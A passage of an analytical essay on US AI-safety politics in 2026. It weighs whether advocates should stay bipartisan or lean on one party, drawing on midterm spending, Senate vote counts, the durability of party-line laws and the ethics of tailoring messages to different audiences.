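Engagious had no control group, however, and reports no sample sizes. The second script also differed from the first in acknowledging that AI risk sounds like science fiction and in calling AI dehumanizing rather than saying it makes people dumber. All the sessions took place before Trump's hoax posts, so participants reacted to the story without knowing that the president would dismiss the fear.

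In both rounds, even some people who did not worry about a catastrophe supported specific rules, such as a "kill switch" and mandatory incident reports. Conservatives preferred these rules to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men objected that nothing would bind China, though most of them supported a binding international agreement.

Deliberative forums on AI have so far addressed other questions. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how, in October 2025, 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions about matters such as jobs, health care and housing. The lab compared them with control groups of 273 and 67, respectively. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers an earlier forum on AI chatbots, and the lab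 has since organized a 2026 forum on AI agents with companies including DoorDash and Microsoft.

A national sample of 202 would include perhaps 70 supporters of each party, too few to detect anything but a large change in the gap between them. The 2019 weekend, with 526 participants, is a better model. Organizers could ask a sample of that size about the chance of an AI catastrophe before and after the discussion, and again some months later.

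## Whether advocates should keep AI risk out of party conflict

Advocates of AI safety disagree about whether to let a party take up their cause. Many have tried to stay neutral, but some now think neutrality wastes an opportunity, because Democrats have won Congress and most voters want rules for AI.

### The case for staying neutral

The argument for neutrality has three premises:

1. When one party adopts a cause, the other tends to turn against it.
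2. Issues that divide the parties stall in Congress.
3. AI safeguards must survive changes of government, so they need support from both parties.

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* warns that advocates can make AI safety partisan by voicing opinions on other subjects. It gives the example of an astronomer who discovers an asteroid heading for Earth but keeps posting about zoning reform, which makes people start to doubt the asteroid. It argues that advocates have to take sides on treaties and licensing, but not on immigration or the Middle East. It proposes that safety organizations base endorsements only on AI, that their public figures keep quiet about other causes, and that the movement recruit champions in both parties.

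One commenter replied that advocates should have joined the left, whose distrust of business might have kept some advocates from working for AI companies. Another answered that much of the left thinks AI is a scam and so doesn't believe it could be powerful enough to be dangerous.

Jeffrey Heninger's advice to activists, published by AI Impacts, draws on the partisan split over the environment. He mainly recommends building alliances in both parties, including with congressional staff and think tank analysts, and continuing to do so after a split has begun. He suggests that Al Gore might have made his 2006 documentary less divisive by working with a Republican such as John McCain. Heninger also warns against badly designed bills, which give opponents something to rally against, and against "mission creep", in which a movement takes on its allies' other causes. He cautions that his advice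 rests heavily on the history of one movement.

Heninger also recommends working on local issues, because national party leaders give voters less guidance on them. Data centers seem well suited to this approach. *The AI factions* (Gage 2026), a guide to the groups competing over AI policy, reports that voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But opposition to data centers often has little to do with catastrophic risk, so a movement that joined it would be taking on a second cause. Heninger therefore advises against committing too deeply to any local partnership.

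The events of September 2026 fit the first premise only loosely. At least 22 elected leaders, mostly Democrats, called for AI legislation within 24 hours of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8, according to *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026). Six days after the resignation, Trump blamed the "AI Hoax" on Democrats. But he was already committed to fast AI development and might have attacked the warnings anyway. In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht attributes some of the hostility of Trump's allies in the technology industry to advocates' own mistakes and hasty political alignments.

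### The case for party pressure

In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, the LessWrong user garrison (2026) rejects the first premise for issues that are popular and prominent. A politician who takes the popular side of such an issue, garrison argues, gains support without making the issue look worse, while partisan criticism hurts whoever holds the unpopular position. Garrison adds that reaching large audiences makes the issue more prominent, and many of the largest audiences are partisan. Garrison also argues that Trump may be the only person who can stop the development of more powerful AI in the next two years, and that he is more likely to act if the issue becomes much more prominent.

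The post gives four examples, and each has a weakness:

- **Tariffs.** Trump backed down under partisan attack. But when he paused most of his new tariffs in April 2025, investors had been selling government bonds heavily, and he acknowledged watching the bond market.
- **Minneapolis.** Trump withdrew immigration agents from the city in early 2026. Federal agents had shot two people dead there, and some Republicans had joined the calls for an investigation.
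- **Biden's border policy.** Republican attacks did not push Biden toward looser rules, and in June 2024 he restricted asylum. This is the best example, but immigration remained among the most divisive issues in the country.
- **Flock cameras.** When Bernie Sanders criticized these licence plate readers, many right-wing users posted that they agreed with him. People who agree are more likely to post, and nobody counted those who liked the cameras more because Sanders opposed them.

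The first three examples show that presidents sometimes retreat from unpopular policies. They do not show whether voters kept their opinion after a rival party adopted it, which is what the first premise is about. Climate change is a bad precedent for garrison here, because limits on air pollution were popular in 1997 and the parties still split. Merkley and Stecula's experiment on Democratic endorsements of climate science also supports the first premise.

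Trump's behaviour since September is mixed evidence on whether an issue's prominence influences presidents. He signed a voluntary accord two weeks after calling AI fears a hoax. But around the election, after months of news about AI, he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. garrison thinks it would be bad if the right became more hostile to AI safety and supports funding right-wing groups that work on AI risk. The two sides still disagree about whether advocates should also welcome campaigns that use AI against one party.

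### What the midterms can show

The 2026 election included both bipartisan and combative campaigns. Public First, a network funded largely by Anthropic and its staff, backed candidates in both parties through super PACs, political funds that can spend without limit but may not coordinate with candidates. Gage reports that the Democrats it backed won and most of the Republicans lost. Two more combative groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, spent against candidates they saw as too friendly to the AI industry, and all of those candidates lost.

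The second result is weak evidence that party pressure works. Gage counts 11 defeats, but Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both groups' lists, so ten people lost, nine of them Republicans. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage cautions that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. Of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future, a network with the opposite aims, 41 were elected, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, largely because the network backed many people in safe seats. A better test would compare the targeted Republicans with untargeted Republicans in similar districts.

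### Votes in the new Congress

The second premise, that divisive issues stall, is easier to check. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin gives the Democrats 56 Senate seats and at least 250 of the 435 in the House. Even if every Democrat supported an AI bill, it would need 4 Republican senators to pass. Overriding a veto from Trump takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so the bill would then need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

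A Democratic bill that no Republican supports would fail. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) expects bipartisan measures, such as controls on chip exports, to have the best chance of passing. Wiblin thinks a bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, but that only another shock at least as great as the Hugging Face attack would change Trump's mind or produce enough votes to override his veto.

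Advocates have also resisted bipartisan bills. Leicht's *The Flood* reports that prominent safety groups rejected Trahan and Obernolte's June draft, which traded state AI laws for federal safety rules, and that one group ran advertisements against Trahan. These groups had allied with unions, child safety campaigners and populists of both parties to protect state laws, and most of those allies would never have accepted the trade. Leicht, who liked the draft, thinks such attacks discourage politicians from proposing compromises.

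### How long party-line laws last

The third premise assumes that laws passed by one party are fragile. The table compares eight major laws. "None" means no member of the other party voted for the final bill.

| Law | Votes from the other party | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare catastrophic coverage, 1988 | Many | Congress repealed it in 1989 |
| Americans with Disabilities Act, 1990 | Many | Congress strengthened it in 2008 |
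| Deficit reduction, 1993 | None | Congress cut its top income tax rate in 2001, but its fuel tax increase remains |
| No Child Left Behind (schools), 2001 | Many | Both parties voted to replace it in 2015 |
| Affordable Care Act (health insurance), 2010 | None | Survived a repeal attempt in 2017 but lost its penalty for being uninsured |
| Tax cuts, 2017 | None | Republicans extended them in 2025 |
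| Pandemic relief, 2021 | None | Mostly expired as planned |
| Inflation Reduction Act, 2022 | None | Lost much of its clean energy support in 2025, but Medicare still negotiates drug prices |

Congress repealed none of the five party-line laws outright, though it cut back three. Of the three bipartisan laws, it repealed one and replaced another. These are well-known examples rather than a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often Congress reverses laws. They do show that votes from both parties are neither necessary nor sufficient for a law to last. Older people forced the repeal of the 1988 law because many resented paying for it, while the Affordable Care Act survived partly because millions of people would have lost insurance if Congress had repealed it.

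The five party-line laws are weaker precedents for AI safety legislation than they appear. Four of them passed through a special budget process that needs only a simple majority in the Senate but is limited mainly to taxes and spending. Rules on testing or licensing AI would probably not qualify. The main part of the Affordable Care Act needed 60 votes, which Democrats briefly had. An AI safety law would also lack an obvious group of defenders, because people can't tell when a law has saved them from a catastrophe, while companies know what compliance costs them.

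A president can weaken a law without repealing it, by appointing hostile officials or not enforcing it. Executive orders are weaker still, because a new president can revoke them. Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, lasted until Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The third premise is therefore strongest for rules that depend on the president's support.

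### Different messages for different audiences

Advocates who want allies in both parties usually have to give them different reasons. Leicht says the case for AI safety must be available "in all languages", so that every politician can explain it to their own voters. Advocates might talk to a hawkish Republican about Chinese theft of AI models and to a progressive Democrat about corporate power.

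Advocates also have reason to talk about concerns other than extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports an experiment on 3,467 British adults in which extinction did the least of the AI harms tested to make people willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner similarly advises starting from everyday worries such as jobs and children.

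Choosing which true reason to mention first is ordinary persuasion. Advocates become deceptive when they give a reason they don't believe, or hide the aim a listener would most want to know about. For example, someone who wants to stop all advanced AI deceives a town by saying that the only issue is its water supply. Advocates can check their own messages by asking whether they would mind each audience hearing what they told the others, since reporters and opponents will often pass it on.

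The advertisements against Trahan are a borderline case. According to Leicht, they omitted the draft bill's safety provisions and linked its limits on state laws to murders and school shootings. The group may sincerely have feared those consequences, but viewers could not have learned from the advertisements that the bill also contained much of what safety advocates wanted.

Heninger prefers that activists be candid even when it makes their case less persuasive, because being caught in a deception damages trust more than a clumsy argument does. He says they can state numerical uncertainty without losing the public's trust. He also advises against mixing facts with policy demands, since people who reject the policy may then dismiss the facts, as solution aversion would predict. An advocate can tell a Republican who opposes a pause, "I think there is a 10% chance of disaster," and debate the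 remedy separately.

### Whose interests neutrality serves

Advocates want safeguards, and most would accept them from either party, but parties also want to win elections, which can conflict with passing a law. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) describes Democrats turning anxiety about AI into a rallying cry. If the party shared credit for a law with Republicans next year, it would have less to campaign on. Republicans could likewise block a law they privately support, to deny Democrats a success.

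Some politicians put legislation ahead of the campaign. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that Congress should act before 2028. Her revised bill would place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies and let the government pause dangerous models. But the essay presents the threat to state laws as a Republican project, even though nearly every Republican senator eventually voted against it. Trahan needs Republican votes for her bill but also wants voters to prefer Democrats.

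Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, argue that AI is a political issue on which voters must decide and demand accountability. On this view, open conflict is useful to voters because it lets them choose between the parties' positions and later punish the winner for failing. If both parties quietly agree on a weak law, someone who wants a strict one has nobody to vote for.

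The weakness of this argument is that Americans vote on many issues at once. A Republican who fears AI but also opposes abortion has no good choice if only Democrats promise AI rules. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* (Herd, 2026) suggests helping to elect a president from either party who is concerned about AI risk. If candidates competed on AI within each party's primary, voters would have a choice without AI becoming a reason to join one side. Commenters objected that too few primary voters care about AI for this to work.

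The public also has an interest in limiting how the government uses its power over AI. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a president could use a vague safety law to shut down companies he dislikes. It recommends a clear threshold for action and judicial review. Such limits could also help a law last, because each party would have less to fear from it when the other holds the White House.

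### Disagreements about facts and about time

Several of these disputes are factual, and researchers could test them. They could tell Republicans that Democrats support a popular AI rule and measure whether Republican support falls; garrison's argument predicts that it would not. They could also repeat the experiment with the parties reversed. Polls before and after a partisan campaign could show whether it made Republican politicians more cautious or their voters more hostile.

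Even if advocates agreed on those facts, they would still have disputes that depend on how much time is left. Wiblin cites evidence that companies could fully automate AI research as early as 2027. If he is right, Trump's decisions matter more than whether a law survives until 2035, and a divisive campaign might be worth the long-term damage if it could influence him. Herd thinks the most careful forecasts put much of the probability in the 2029–2033 presidential term. On that timeline, the next president matters more, and lasting hostility from one party would do much more harm.

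How soon the danger might arrive also affects whether advocates should accept a compromise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a modest bipartisan law would certainly pass now and cut the risk of catastrophe by 20%. Refusing it would give a 50% chance of a strict law in 2029 that cuts the risk by 50%, so waiting would cut the risk by 25% on average if the danger arrives after 2029. If there is a probability *p* that it arrives sooner, the average cut from waiting falls to 25% × (1 − *p*), and the modest law is better when *p* is above 20%. This calculation assumes that passing the modest law would rule out a strict one later. If it instead made a strict law easier to pass, advocates would have little reason to wait.
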